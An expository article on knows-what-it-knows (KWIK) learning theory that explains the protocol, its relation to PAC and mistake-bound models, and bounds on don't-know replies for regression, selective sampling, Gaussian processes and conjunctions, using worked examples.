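# Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning, and how many examples a learner needs from a teacher

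## What does it mean for a learner to know what it knows?

Knows-what-it-knows (KWIK) learning is a mathematical model of machine learning in which a program receives a stream of questions. Every answer it gives must be accurate, but it may reply "I don't know" a limited number of times, and after each such reply it sees the right answer or a noisy version of it. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) proposed the model in *Knows What It Knows* for use in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing the results. Researchers have since used it to work out how many exploratory steps, demonstrations or questions to a teacher an agent needs before it can act well.

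### Learning from examples

Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, starts with a man and his robot on a bench in a busy part of town. As each person walks past, the man tells the robot "That's a male" or "That's not a male". The next afternoon, the robot labels the people who pass and is right 96 percent of the time.

In that story, each passer-by is an *input*, written x, and the man's remark is a *label*, written y. The true rule that connects them is the *target function*, h*, and the robot has to find a rule that agrees with h* on people it has never seen. Sloan points out that if every possible division of people into two groups were equally likely to be right, the learner would have no basis for generalising from the labels. The theorist therefore supplies a *hypothesis class* H, a set of functions that the learner assumes contains h*. H might contain all straight lines,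 or all rules that join two features with an "and". A problem is *realizable* if h* belongs to H, and *agnostic* if it may not. The basic KWIK model assumes the problem is realizable.

The robot gets four people in a hundred wrong, and its output doesn't show which four. This hardly matters on a park bench, but it does in medicine. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) uses the example of a general practitioner faced with ambiguous symptoms. The doctor can risk a diagnosis, which may be catastrophic if it is wrong, or refer the patient to a specialist, which will almost certainly cost time and money. A learner that can also refer cases needs some way of telling which ones to refer.

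### The KWIK protocol

Li and his colleagues set the model out as a game between a learner and an *environment*, which is simply whatever supplies the inputs. Both sides know the hypothesis class H and two small numbers, ε and δ. A run of the game goes like this:

1. The environment picks a target function h* from H and keeps it hidden.
2. The environment picks an input x and shows it to the learner.
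3. The learner outputs either a prediction ŷ or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "I don't know".
4. If the output was ⊥, the learner observes a label for x. If it was a prediction, the learner observes nothing.
5. The game returns to step 2, for as long as the run lasts.

In the simplest version, the label is exactly y = h*(x). In noisy versions, the label is either y plus a random error that averages to zero, or a yes-or-no outcome that is yes with probability y. Learning the bias of a coin is an example of the yes-or-no version, where y is the chance of heads and the learner sees one toss each time it outputs ⊥.

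The learner must meet two requirements. The first is that every prediction must lie within ε of the truth, so that |ŷ − y| ≤ ε. A single prediction outside that margin makes the whole run a failure, and a run may fail with probability at most δ. Some chance of failure is allowed because labels can be noisy. A fair coin, for instance, will occasionally land heads ten times in a row and mislead any learner that watches it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there must be at least a 95 percent chance that every prediction is within 0.1 of the truth, however long the run is.

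The other requirement is that the learner give at most B(ε, δ) don't-know replies (⊥) over the whole run. This number, called the *KWIK bound*, should ideally grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the parameters that describe H. For a problem with n yes-or-no features, n² or n³ such replies would be acceptable but 2ⁿ would not. Without this limit, a program could meet the accuracy requirement by always outputting ⊥. The limit must hold even if h* lies outside H, although the accuracy requirement no longer applies in that case.

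The environment in this game is *adversarial*, meaning that it may choose the target and the inputs in whatever way is worst for the learner. This assumption is useful even if real environments aren't malicious, because a guarantee proved for the worst possible sequence of inputs holds for every other sequence too.

Step 4 makes the model strict because a KWIK learner gets no feedback on the answers it gives. It cannot learn from a wrong answer, so it has to be sure before it answers.

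### Two older models

KWIK learning borrows from two models of the 1980s. Leslie Valiant introduced the first, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, in 1984, and Rivest and Sloan (1988) define it compactly in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. A learner draws labelled examples at random from a fixed, unknown distribution D. It must then produce, in polynomial time, a rule that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has less than an ε chance of misclassifying a fresh input from D. The definition allows for the error ε because some inputs are so rare that the learner may never meet anything like them in training, and for the failure probability δ because the whole training sample will occasionally be very unrepresentative.

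Nick Littlestone's *mistake-bound* (MB) model does not assume that inputs are drawn from a distribution. An adversary picks the inputs one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the true one. A mistake bound is a proven limit on the total number of wrong predictions, whatever the sequence of inputs. It does not restrict when the mistakes happen, so the last one may come after a million correct predictions.

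| | PAC | Mistake bound | KWIK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the inputs | Chance, from one fixed distribution | An adversary | An adversary |
| When labels arrive | In training, before the learner has to answer | After each answer | Only after a don't-know reply |
| Wrong answers | Allowed on a small share of inputs | Allowed, up to the bound | Not allowed, except in a failed run |
| What the theorist counts | Training examples and computing time | Wrong answers | Don't-know replies |

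The symbol ε means different things in the first and last columns. In PAC learning, it is the share of inputs on which the rule may be wrong, so Sloan's robot would pass with ε set at 0.05. In KWIK learning, it is the largest error allowed in any answer, and no share of the inputs is exempt from that limit.

Any KWIK learner can become a mistake-bound learner by guessing whenever it would have output ⊥. Each guess adds at most one mistake, so the limit on don't-know replies becomes a limit on mistakes. Converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can increase the limit exponentially, so KWIK is the stricter model.

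Other researchers had already let learners opt out. In *selective sampling*, a learner requests labels at random, with a probability that changes as it learns, and the theory limits the expected number of mistakes and requests. Li and colleagues note that these algorithms are not KWIK algorithms as they stand, because a KWIK learner must, with high probability, make no mistakes. In *apple tasting*, the learner sees a label only if it predicts one particular outcome, just as a person finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. The learner therefore requests information by making a prediction, whereas in the KWIK model these are separate actions.

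### Agents that choose their own data

The demand for certainty makes more sense when the learner is part of an agent. Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's world as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of each possible next state. The reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and its *value* is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, often with later rewards counting for less. A *model-based* learner estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from experience, then uses those estimates to compute a good policy, which is called planning.

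When a reinforcement learning agent estimates how its environment behaves, it is doing ordinary learning from examples, where the input is a state and an action and the label is what happened next. But the inputs do not come from a fixed distribution, because the agent's policy determines which states it visits, and the policy depends on what the agent has learned so far. PAC guarantees therefore do not cover such data, but KWIK guarantees do because they hold for any sequence of inputs.

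A second difficulty is that an error in the estimates can prevent its own correction. An agent that overestimates the cost of an action will avoid that action, and so never collect the observation that would correct the estimate. Li and colleagues built a small navigation problem to show how this happens.

### The route the agent never tries

An agent travels repeatedly from a source to a destination through a small network with three routes. Each edge of the network has a *cost vector*, a list of three numbers that the agent can see. The cost of crossing an edge is the dot product of that vector with a weight vector w (multiply the matching entries and add). The weight vector is w = [1, 2, 0], but the agent does not know this. It learns the cost of an edge only by crossing it, and its task is to minimize the number of trips on which it does not take the cheapest route.

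Every route includes four edges with the vector [1, 1, 1], each of which costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The routes differ in their remaining edges:

| Route | Remaining edges | True cost | Cost if w were [1, 1, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | [0, 0, 1] and [0, 0, 1] | 12 | 14 |
| Middle | [1, 0, 0] | 13 | 13 |
| Bottom | [0, 1, 1] and [0, 0, 0] | 14 | 14 |

(The paper prints 15 for the bottom route in one place and 14 in another. Its edge labels add up to 14.)

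Suppose the agent starts with the middle route, which has the fewest edges. It observes a cost of 3 four times and a cost of 1 once. A standard regression method could then choose the weights [1, 1, 1], which fit these observations perfectly. Least squares will choose them if it breaks ties in favour of the shortest weight vector. These weights predict a cost of 13 for the middle route and 14 for each of the others, so the agent takes the middle route again, observes the same costs, and has no reason to change its estimate. It will keep taking the middle route forever, at a cost of 13 a trip, even though another route costs 12.

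More data from the middle route would not help. The weights [1, 0, 2] also fit everything the agent has seen and would make the top route cost 16, but no observation on the middle route can distinguish them from the true weights. The regression method picks one of the many weight vectors that fit and returns a single number for the top route, without indicating that the data don't determine that route's cost.

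A KWIK learner works out which costs can be deduced from the data. The vector [0, 1, 1] on the bottom route equals [1, 1, 1] − [1, 0, 0], so its cost must be 3 − 1 = 2 whatever w is. The bottom route therefore costs 14, and the agent can rule it out without trying it. But no combination of [1, 1, 1] and [1, 0, 0] gives [0, 0, 1], so the learner outputs ⊥ for that edge.

The agent decides separately how to act on the ⊥. Here it provisionally assumes that the undetermined edge costs nothing, which puts the top route at 12, low enough to be worth a trip. On the second trip it crosses the edge and finds that the cost is zero. It has now seen three independent vectors, enough to solve for w exactly, and it keeps to the top route from then on. If the true weights had been [1, 0, 2], it would have wasted one trip and gone back to the middle route.

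The same reasoning shows that, with vectors of length d, the agent takes a suboptimal route at most d times. On every trip it either takes a cheapest route or learns the cost of a vector that is linearly independent of all those it has seen, which can happen at most d times. In the example, the limit was three and the agent took one suboptimal route.

In this model, whether the learner knows an answer depends on both the data and the hypothesis class. The learner knows the cost of [0, 1, 1] because every weight vector that fits the observations gives the same cost. This relies on the assumption that costs are linear. If they were not, the learner would still get 2 by subtraction and report it as known, but it might be wrong.

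### Where the idea came from

Li and colleagues took the idea of tracking what an agent has yet to learn from existing reinforcement-learning algorithms. These include E³ (short for "explicit explore or exploit"), by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, and R-max, by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. R-max sorts transition probabilities into known and unknown and steers the agent towards the unknown ones. The 2008 paper isolates the property of the learning component that makes this work, which is that it predicts accurately and refuses to predict only a bounded number of times. Any learner with that property could then replace the tables of counts that R-max keeps.

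Twenty years earlier, Rivest and Sloan had arrived at a similar demand while studying how a teacher could help a learner. Valiant had given strong evidence that no efficient program can learn arbitrary Boolean formulas (rules built from "and", "or" and "not") from random examples alone. Rivest and Sloan therefore proposed a more helpful teacher, who breaks a complicated concept into simple parts and teaches one part per lesson. Their running example is a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependant. One lesson covers "my child or my parent", another covers "under 19 or in college", and later lessons combine the earlier ones into the full rule.

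In such a scheme, errors from the early lessons can spoil the later ones. Sloan credits the remedy to his supervisor, who asked, "Well, why not just keep all the possibilities for the right function?" In each lesson the learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples, a set called the *version space*. This set stays manageable because each lesson adds only a single "and" or "or". In later lessons the learner uses an example only if all the surviving candidates for each earlier part agree on it. The true formula is always among the candidates, so when they all agree, they must be right.

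The learning method produces a program with three possible outputs: "Yes", "No" and "I don't know". Rivest and Sloan call the method *reliable* if the program's "Yes" and "No" are never wrong. A program that always outputs "I don't know" meets this standard, so they also require the method to be useful, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the program outputs "I don't know" on no more than a fraction ε of inputs. Their taxpayer might have to answer "I don't know" about an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, but such cases are rare.

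KWIK learning is stricter in one respect. "Hardly ever" has a meaning only if inputs come from a fixed distribution, whereas a KWIK learner must keep its refusals within a fixed total even if an adversary sends it one strange descendant after another. Rivest and Sloan's learner, however, can give more information about its own ignorance than ⊥ alone. It keeps a separate list of candidates for each part of the concept, so it can identify the part on which the candidates disagree and ask the teacher for more help with that part alone.

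## How does a learner tell known from unknown, and how many questions does that take?

A KWIK learner can answer safely when all the functions that still fit its observations give the same or nearly the same answer. When they disagree, it must output ⊥ to ask a question. KWIK algorithms differ in how they check for disagreement, and their bounds on the number of questions depend on how quickly the labels remove it.

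### Finite problems without noise

The simplest KWIK algorithm is *memorization*. The learner outputs ⊥ when an input is new, stores the label it receives, and repeats that label if the input comes up again. Since it never asks about an input twice, it asks at most |X| questions, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. Memorization works for any hypothesis class if |X| is finite and the labels contain no noise, but the learner does not generalise from one input to another.

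*Enumeration* does generalise, because it uses the hypothesis class H. The learner keeps a version space, which at first contains every hypothesis in H, and computes what each remaining hypothesis predicts for the current input. If they all predict the same label, the learner outputs that label. Otherwise it outputs ⊥, sees the true label and deletes every hypothesis that predicted a different one. Each question removes at least one hypothesis and the true one always remains, so the learner asks at most |H| − 1 questions.

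Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bar. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. Each evening the owner sees who has come in and must predict whether there will be a fight, without knowing who the two men are. With 10 regulars there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible groups, so memorization may take 1,024 questions. But there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to choose an instigator and a peacemaker, so enumeration takes at most 89.

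The owner knows some answers from the start. There will be no fight in an empty bar, and none when all ten regulars are in, because the peacemaker is then among them. If five regulars come in and a fight breaks out, the instigator must be one of those five and the peacemaker one of the five who stayed away, which leaves 25 pairs. If one man comes in alone and there is no fight, he isn't the instigator, which removes nine pairs. The first question always removes at least nine of the 90 pairs, so the owner will need fewer than 89 questions. The general bound is higher because it covers classes in which each label removes only one hypothesis.

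The learner cannot speed things up by going with the majority of the remaining hypotheses. If all but one predict peace, it must still output ⊥, because the exception may be correct. It also has to keep track of every hypothesis, which takes too much time and memory when H is very large.

### Infinite classes

Enumeration doesn't work if H is infinite, as it is for the linear functions f(x) = w · x with n unknown weights. A learner can still ask few questions if it works out directly which answers the data determine. For linear functions without noise, the linear-independence test from the navigation example identifies those answers, and the learner asks at most n questions.

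Li and colleagues give another example from geometry. The target function is the distance from the input to an unknown point c in the plane. Suppose the first input is (0, 0) and its label is 5, so c lies on a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0). The second input is (6, 0), and its label is also 5. The two circles cross at (3, 4) and (3, −4), so c must be one of those points.

The learner can't tell which candidate is c, but it can already answer for any input on the horizontal axis, because each is equally far from both candidates. The input (3, 0), for example, is 4 away from both. The input (3, 1), however, is 3 away from one candidate and 5 away from the other, so the learner outputs ⊥, and the label identifies c. The learner therefore never needs more than three questions, or d + 1 in a space of d dimensions. If the environment keeps choosing inputs from the axis, the learner will never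 find c, but it can still answer all of them correctly.

### Coins and dice

With noisy labels, a single observation no longer rules out a hypothesis for certain, so the learner has to average several observations. The simplest case is a coin with an unknown probability p of landing heads. The learner outputs ⊥ for the first T tosses, then outputs the fraction of those tosses that landed heads and keeps that answer from then on.

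Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value, determines how large T must be. The chance that the fraction of heads is more than ε away from p is at most 2e^(−2Tε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for T gives

T = (1/2ε²) ln(2/δ).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the formula gives 184.4, so the learner needs 185 tosses. Raising confidence by cutting δ to 0.005 increases the number only to 300, but raising accuracy by cutting ε to 0.01, with δ still at 0.05, increases it to 18,445. Because the learner settles on one estimate, the same δ covers the chance of error over a run of any length.

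A die with N faces is like N coins, one for each face, where a coin lands heads if its face comes up. Each roll tosses all N coins at once. If the estimate for each coin fails with probability at most δ/N, the chance that any of them fails is at most δ, so the learner needs (1/2ε²) ln(2N/δ) rolls. For a six-sided die, with the same ε and δ as before, that is 275 rolls.

This makes the probability of each face accurate, but small errors on many faces can add up. A learner may instead need the probability of every event to be within ε, including events such as "an even number". A six-sided die has 2⁶ = 64 events. Two are trivial (some face comes up, no face comes up), and the other 62 form 31 pairs of opposites. Opposite events have errors of the same size, so the problem is equivalent to estimating the biases of 31 coins, and 357 rolls are enough. Each extra face doubles the number of events,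 but the bound depends on the logarithm of that number, so the number of rolls grows roughly in proportion to N.

### Linear functions with noisy labels

A learner estimating a coin's bias sees the same input every time, but in a noisy linear problem every input may be new. The learner then has to judge how well it can predict an input's label from the labels of other inputs. *Online Linear Regression and Its Application to Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Strehl and Littman, gave an algorithm for this problem and introduced the name KWIK.

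In this version, each input x is a vector of n numbers with length at most 1. Its label lies between −1 and 1 and has expected value w · x, where the unknown weight vector w also has length at most 1. The learner must predict w · x to within ε. The environment may choose each input after seeing all the earlier inputs and labels.

The learner stores every input whose label it has seen as a row of a matrix X. It then measures how much data it has in each direction of the input space by squaring the components of the stored inputs along that direction and adding them up. (In technical terms, the directions are the eigenvectors of XᵀX, and the sums are its eigenvalues.) It treats a direction as explored if the sum is at least 1, and it computes two quantities for each new input x:

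- The vector v̄ is the part of x that lies along unexplored directions.
- The rest of x is a weighted sum of stored inputs, and q̄ is the list of weights in that sum.

If ‖q̄‖ is below a threshold α₁ and ‖v̄‖ is below a threshold α₂, the learner predicts with the weight vector of length at most 1 that best fits the stored labels by least squares. Otherwise, it outputs ⊥.

When ‖v̄‖ is small, the learner's ignorance hardly matters for this input. The learner may know nothing about w along the unexplored directions, but two weight vectors of length at most 1 differ by at most 2, so the unexplored part of x can change the answer by at most 2‖v̄‖. Strehl and Littman set α₂, the limit on ‖v̄‖, to ε/4, so this part contributes at most half of the permitted error.

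A small ‖q̄‖ means that the noise averages out. Suppose the learner has seen k labels for the input [1, 0]. To reproduce [1, 0] from the stored inputs, it gives each of the k copies a weight of 1/k, so the vector of weights, q̄, has length 1/√k. This is 1 after one observation and 0.1 after a hundred. The noise in an average of k labels shrinks at the same rate. For other inputs too, the ordinary least squares prediction is a sum of the stored labels weighted by q̄, so its noise is proportional to ‖q̄‖.

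Suppose the learner has 100 labels for [1, 0] and none for anything else. The input [0, 1] is entirely in an unexplored direction, so ‖v̄‖ = 1 and the learner outputs ⊥. The input [0.9, 0.1] is mostly familiar, with ‖q̄‖ = 0.09, but its unexplored part has length 0.1. If ε = 0.1, this length exceeds α₂ = 0.025, so the learner outputs ⊥ again. It has no data on the second weight, which might be large enough to move the answer by nearly 0.1 in either direction.

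### Where n³/ε⁴ comes from

Strehl and Littman prove that their learner asks at most Õ(n³/ε⁴) questions, where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. Each time an input fails either test, the learner adds a row to X, which gives it more data in a direction where it had too little. Strehl and Littman first use an earlier result by Peter Auer to show that at most about n/α₁² + n/α₂² inputs can fail, again leaving out logarithmic factors.

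The thresholds must then be small enough to guarantee accurate answers. Suppose the learner gives an answer that is wrong by more than ε. The unexplored part of the input accounts for at most ε/2 of this error, so the rest must come from the explored part. When ‖q̄‖ is tiny, that is possible only if the learner's weight vector also makes large errors on the stored inputs. Such a weight vector would almost certainly fit the stored labels worse than the true weights do, which contradicts the learner's choice of the weight vector that fits best.

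The words "almost certainly" are justified only for one wrong weight vector picked before the labels arrive, but the learner picks from infinitely many after seeing the labels. Strehl and Littman therefore cover the space of weight vectors with a fine grid and make the argument hold for all the grid points at once. The number of grid points grows exponentially with n, so α₁ has to shrink to about ε²/n to allow for them all. Substituting this into n/α₁² gives n³/ε⁴.

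For n = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is 10 million, before constants and logarithms, while the same problem without noise takes 10 questions. Part of the increase comes from the method rather than the problem. If n = 1 and every input is the number 1, the learner only has to estimate an average, which takes on the order of 1/ε² observations, as for a coin, but the regression bound gives 1/ε⁴.

Li and colleagues listed as an open problem whether there is a general way to turn a noise-free KWIK algorithm into one that works with noisy data. When they wrote, nobody had found a bound for the noisy version of the problem of the unknown point in the plane, although the noise-free version takes only three questions.

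### A simpler test

*Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (Walsh, Szita and colleagues, 2012; first presented at a conference in 2009) replaced the two tests with one. Its learner starts with n invented observations, one for each weight, each implying that its weight is zero. These give the learner a definite prediction for any input, but also distort the prediction. If the real data greatly outweigh the invented data, the distortion is small and the learner can answer.

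The learner computes Q = (I + XᵀX)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, and outputs ⊥ for an input x unless ‖Qx‖ is below a threshold α₀. After 100 labels for [1, 0], ‖Qx‖ is 1/101 for that input and still 1 for [0, 1]. ‖Qx‖ therefore accounts for both noise and missing data.

A short proof bounds the number of questions. The trace of Q, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, starts at n and never falls below zero. Walsh and colleagues show that each question lowers it by at least α₀²/2, so the learner asks at most 2n/α₀² questions, however the environment chooses the inputs. They then argue that a threshold of about ε² is small enough for accuracy, which would give a bound of about n/ε⁴, smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of nearly n².

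The argument that the predictions are accurate is weaker than the argument for the number of questions. The error in a prediction includes a weighted sum of past noise, which Walsh and colleagues limit with Azuma's inequality. That inequality requires each weight to be fixed before its noise appears. Here the weights depend on later inputs, which an environment can choose based on the noisy labels it has seen. Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009) issued a revised version as a technical report at the end of that year. In its abstract they claim improvements in computing time and storage but not in the number of questions. It seems safest to regard n/ε⁴ as unproven for environments that react to the labels.

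The learner keeps one n × n matrix and one vector instead of every past observation. Its computation per step is proportional to n² and doesn't grow as the run gets longer.

Walsh and colleagues also applied linear regression to problems that don't look linear. For example, an action might make a robot pick up either object A or object B, with unknown probabilities. If the robot already holds both, the two outcomes look identical, so the learner can't count how often each one happens. But the probability of an observation is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes that would produce it. This sum is the dot product of a vector of ones and zeros with the vector of unknown probabilities, so it is a linear function that the learner observes with noise. The same method works when an agent sees only its total reward and has to work out how much each part of the situation contributed.

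Walsh and colleagues tested the reward learner in a simulated stock market with three sectors of two stocks each, running each method 20 times for 250 steps. Agents with the new regression algorithm found good policies sooner than agents with Strehl and Littman's. An agent that memorized a separate reward for every situation took far longer, and one that combined ordinary regression with occasional random actions did not find the right model. They set the thresholds in both KWIK algorithms to 1.0, which is much looser than the theorems require, so the experiment supports using the tests to guide exploration but provides little evidence about the bounds.

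### Inputs fixed in advance

Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Orabona (2009), in *Robust Bounds for Classification via Selective Sampling*, obtained a much smaller bound by assuming a weaker environment. Their learner predicts a label, +1 or −1, for every input and then decides whether to ask for the true one. The label's expected value, called the *margin*, is a linear function of the input. The sign of the margin gives the best guess, and its size shows how far the odds are from even. A margin of 0.8 means that the label is +1 with probability 0.9.

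With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner estimates the margin to within ε on every step without a query. This is the KWIK accuracy requirement, with queries in place of don't-know replies. Over T steps, the number of queries is at most of order

(n/ε²) · ln(T/δ) · ln(ln(T/δ)/ε),

or Õ(n/ε²) for short. For n = 10 and ε = 0.1, n/ε² is 1,000, compared with 10 million for n³/ε⁴.

The proof gives each input a novelty score, which is high if the input points in a direction where the learner has few labels. The scores of all N queried inputs add up to at most n ln(1 + N/n). The learner queries an input only if its score is at least about ε²/ln(T/δ), so the cap on the total limits the number of queries. Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors also state that any algorithm that is to learn every such function with high confidence needs at least on the order of n/ε² queries, so their learner makes as few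 queries as possible, up to logarithmic factors.

This result differs from a true KWIK bound in two ways. The milder one is that it depends on T, the length of the run, while a KWIK bound must hold for a run of any length. However, the limit on queries grows very slowly with T. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, extending a run from a thousand steps to a million raises the limit by a factor of about 1.9, ignoring constants.

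The more serious condition is that the environment must fix the whole sequence of inputs in advance. The learner looks only at inputs, not labels, when deciding whether to query. If the inputs are fixed, so are the queries, and the noise in one label doesn't affect which inputs come next. The errors are then independent and average out. A reinforcement-learning agent breaks this condition as soon as it acts on what it has learned. Strehl and Littman's larger bound covers that case. Later selective-sampling algorithms also handle environments that react to the learner, but their guarantees limit the total loss from wrong predictions, not the error of each answer.

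In a first experiment, Cesa-Bianchi and his co-authors generated 10,000 random points on a circle and tried many values of ε. The largest error always stayed below ε, and the number of queries grew in line with 1/ε². The error was often far below ε and hardly changed as ε varied, so the learner requested many labels it did not need.

For tests on real data, they therefore fixed ε at 1 and removed the dependence on T, which also removed the guarantee. On census records, the learner needed labels for less than 6 percent of the 32,561 examples before its performance levelled off, and it did slightly better than an older algorithm from *Worst-Case Analysis of Selective Sampling for Linear Classification* (Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Zaniboni, 2006). The older algorithm asks for labels at random, with a probability that falls as the estimated margin grows. On 40,000 Reuters news stories, the algorithms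 needed more than 35 percent of the labels, and the older one did better. The 2009 paper suggests that the news data may be harder for its method because each story contains only a tiny fraction of the 138,860 possible features. In such data, the similarity between inputs may be a poor guide to which labels would be useful.

### Gaussian processes

All these regression methods assume that the target is linear in some known set of features. A *Gaussian process* instead makes an assumption about how smooth the target is. It treats the unknown function's values as jointly normal random variables, and a covariance function specifies how closely the values at any two inputs are related. After some observations, it gives a mean and a variance for the value at every input. A learner can predict the mean when the variance is low enough and output ⊥ otherwise.

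The variance serves the same purpose as ‖q̄‖ and ‖v̄‖. It is high for an input unlike any the learner has observed, and it falls as the learner receives labels for nearby inputs. With a linear covariance function, it is essentially the same as the novelty score in selective sampling.

Jung and Stone (2012) used Gaussian processes in an agent for continuous worlds where each action has a predictable result, in *Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration*. Grande, Walsh and How (2014) supplied the missing theory in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*. They proved that Gaussian processes are KWIK-learnable and used this result to show that an agent of this type explores efficiently.

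The number of questions the learner needs depends on the covariance function. If values stay closely related over long distances, a few labels can cover the whole input space. If the relation fades quickly, the learner needs labels in every small neighbourhood, and the number of neighbourhoods can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Building larger learners from smaller ones

Many problems break down into parts that a learner can already handle. If k smaller learners have KWIK bounds B₁ to Bₖ, simple rules give a bound for the whole:

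| Rule | What the combined learner predicts | Most questions it can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Input partition | One function, with a separate learner for each of k regions of the input space | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
| Cross product | A list of k outputs from a list of k inputs | Σ Bᵢ(ε, δ/k) |
| Output combination | The sum of k outputs for the same input | Σ Bᵢ(ε/k, δ/k) |
| Union | A noise-free function from one of k classes | (k − 1) + Σ Bᵢ |
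| Noisy union | The probability of a "yes", from one of k classes | O((k/ε²) ln(k/δ)) + Σ Bᵢ(ε/4, δ/(k + 1)) |

In an *input partition*, the combined learner passes each input to the learner responsible for that region. With ten different coins, for example, each coin's learner may fail with probability δ/10, so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this raises the number of tosses per coin from 185 to 300, for a total of 3,000. In a *cross product*, every learner works on its own part of the input at the same time, and the combined learner outputs ⊥ if any of them does. Each ⊥ gets at least one learner a label it needed, so the total number of ⊥s can't exceed the sum of the learners' bounds.

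*Output combination* takes more questions because errors add up. If the answer is the sum of k predictions, each must be accurate to within ε/k, which for coins multiplies the number of questions per coin by about k². The learner must also receive a separate label for each part. If it receives only the total, it needs linear regression instead.

A *union* is for cases where the learner doesn't know which of k types of function it is dealing with. It runs one learner for each type and outputs ⊥ if any of them does, or if their predictions differ. It then deletes every learner whose prediction was wrong. The learners can output ⊥ at most Σ Bᵢ times in total, and their predictions can differ at most k − 1 times, because each disagreement removes a learner. (The formula in the 2008 paper has 1 − k, but the paper's argument gives k − 1.) This count relies on the rule that a KWIK bound must hold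 even if the target lies outside the hypothesis class. Some of the types may be wrong, and without that rule their learners could output ⊥ forever.

Li and colleagues work through an example with two types of function on the number line. The target is either a straight line, f(x) = mx + b, or the distance to an unknown point, f(x) = |x − c|. Two noise-free labels at different inputs are enough to determine either type:

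1. The first input is 2. Neither learner can answer, so the combined learner outputs ⊥ and sees the label 2.
2. The second input is 8. The distance learner has narrowed c down to 0 or 4, and the line learner still has many lines to choose from. The combined learner outputs ⊥ again and sees the label 4.
3. The third input is 1. The distance learner now has c = 4, the only point that is 2 away from 2 and 4 away from 8, so it predicts 3. The line learner has found the only line through both observations, f(x) = x/3 + 4/3, and predicts 5/3. Since they disagree, the combined learner outputs ⊥ and sees the label 3.

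The combined learner deletes the line learner and uses the distance function from then on. It has asked three questions, fewer than the bound of (2 − 1) + 2 + 2 = 5. Any other third input would also have ruled out the line learner, because the line and the distance function agree only at 2 and 8, the two inputs already labelled.

When labels are noisy, a single label can't show which of two disagreeing learners is wrong. If one learner predicts a 70 percent chance of "yes" and another predicts 40 percent, a single "yes" is compatible with both. The *noisy union* therefore requires each learner to be accurate to within ε/4. When two predictions lie within ε of each other, the combined learner outputs their average. The correct learner's prediction is at most ε/4 from the truth and at most ε/2 from the average, so the average is at most 3ε/4 from the truth.

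When the predictions are further apart, the combined learner outputs ⊥ and adds each learner's squared error to a running total. After (8/ε²) ln(3/δ) such disagreements, it can drop the learner with the larger total and be confident that it has kept the right one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that takes 3,276 questions, compared with one in the noise-free case. For k learners, where k is more than two, Li and colleagues compare them in pairs. The number of pairs grows with k², but a more careful analysis shows that the comparisons need only on the order of k ln k questions.

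These rules can be combined in layers. Suppose a machine's state consists of several variables, such as temperature and pressure, and the next value of each depends on only a few of the others, but the learner doesn't know which. Li and colleagues use coin learners in the bottom layer to estimate the individual probabilities. An input partition assigns one coin learner to each combination of relevant values and action, and a cross product joins the predictions for the separate variables. The top layer is a noisy union, which treats each possible pattern of dependence as a separate type of function and discards the patterns that predict badly.

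## Which functions force the learner to ask too often?

The learners described so far ask few questions because each label determines the answers for many other inputs. In some simple classes, a label can determine almost no other answers, so a KWIK learner has to ask about nearly every input it meets. A mistake-bound learner, which is allowed to guess, can often learn the same classes with only a few errors.

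### Questions and mistakes

Without noise, a KWIK learner that guesses instead of outputting ⊥ makes at most as many mistakes as its KWIK bound allows questions, but converting a mistake-bound learner into a KWIK learner can raise the bound exponentially. Balsubramani gives the example of a class in which each function is true for exactly one string of n bits. A mistake-bound learner can predict "false" every time until it is wrong, and that one mistake reveals the string. A KWIK learner can't predict "false" for a string it hasn't seen, because the function might be true for that string. If the adversary labels every string false, the learner has to ask for the labels of 2ⁿ − 1 strings (1,023 for n = 10) before only one candidate is left.

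### Conjunctions

The same thing happens with *monotone conjunctions*, a more natural class. Each joins some of n yes-or-no variables with "and", without using "not", as in "variables 2 and 5 are both 1". With 10 variables there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such rules, including the empty one, which is true for every input.

Suppose the adversary shows the 252 inputs that have exactly five ones, in any order, and labels each of them false. One of these inputs has its ones at variables 1 to 5. The conjunction of those five variables is true for this input and false for the other 251, since each of them has a zero among the first five variables. The conjunction of all ten variables is false for all 252. When the input comes up, both conjunctions fit every label so far but disagree about the input itself, so the learner must output ⊥. The same argument applies to each of the other inputs, so the learner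 asks 252 questions.

Those questions rule out only the 638 conjunctions with five or fewer variables, leaving 386 candidates. The same construction forces 184,756 questions with 20 variables and about 155 million with 30.

The adversary can force even more questions by choosing the order. It shows the all-zeros input first, then the inputs with a single one, then those with two, and so on. For each new input, the conjunction of the variables set to 1 is false on every earlier input, because no earlier input has ones in all those places. The learner therefore has to ask about every input except the all-ones input, a total of 1,023 questions. This is the largest number possible, because enumeration never needs more than |H| − 1 questions.

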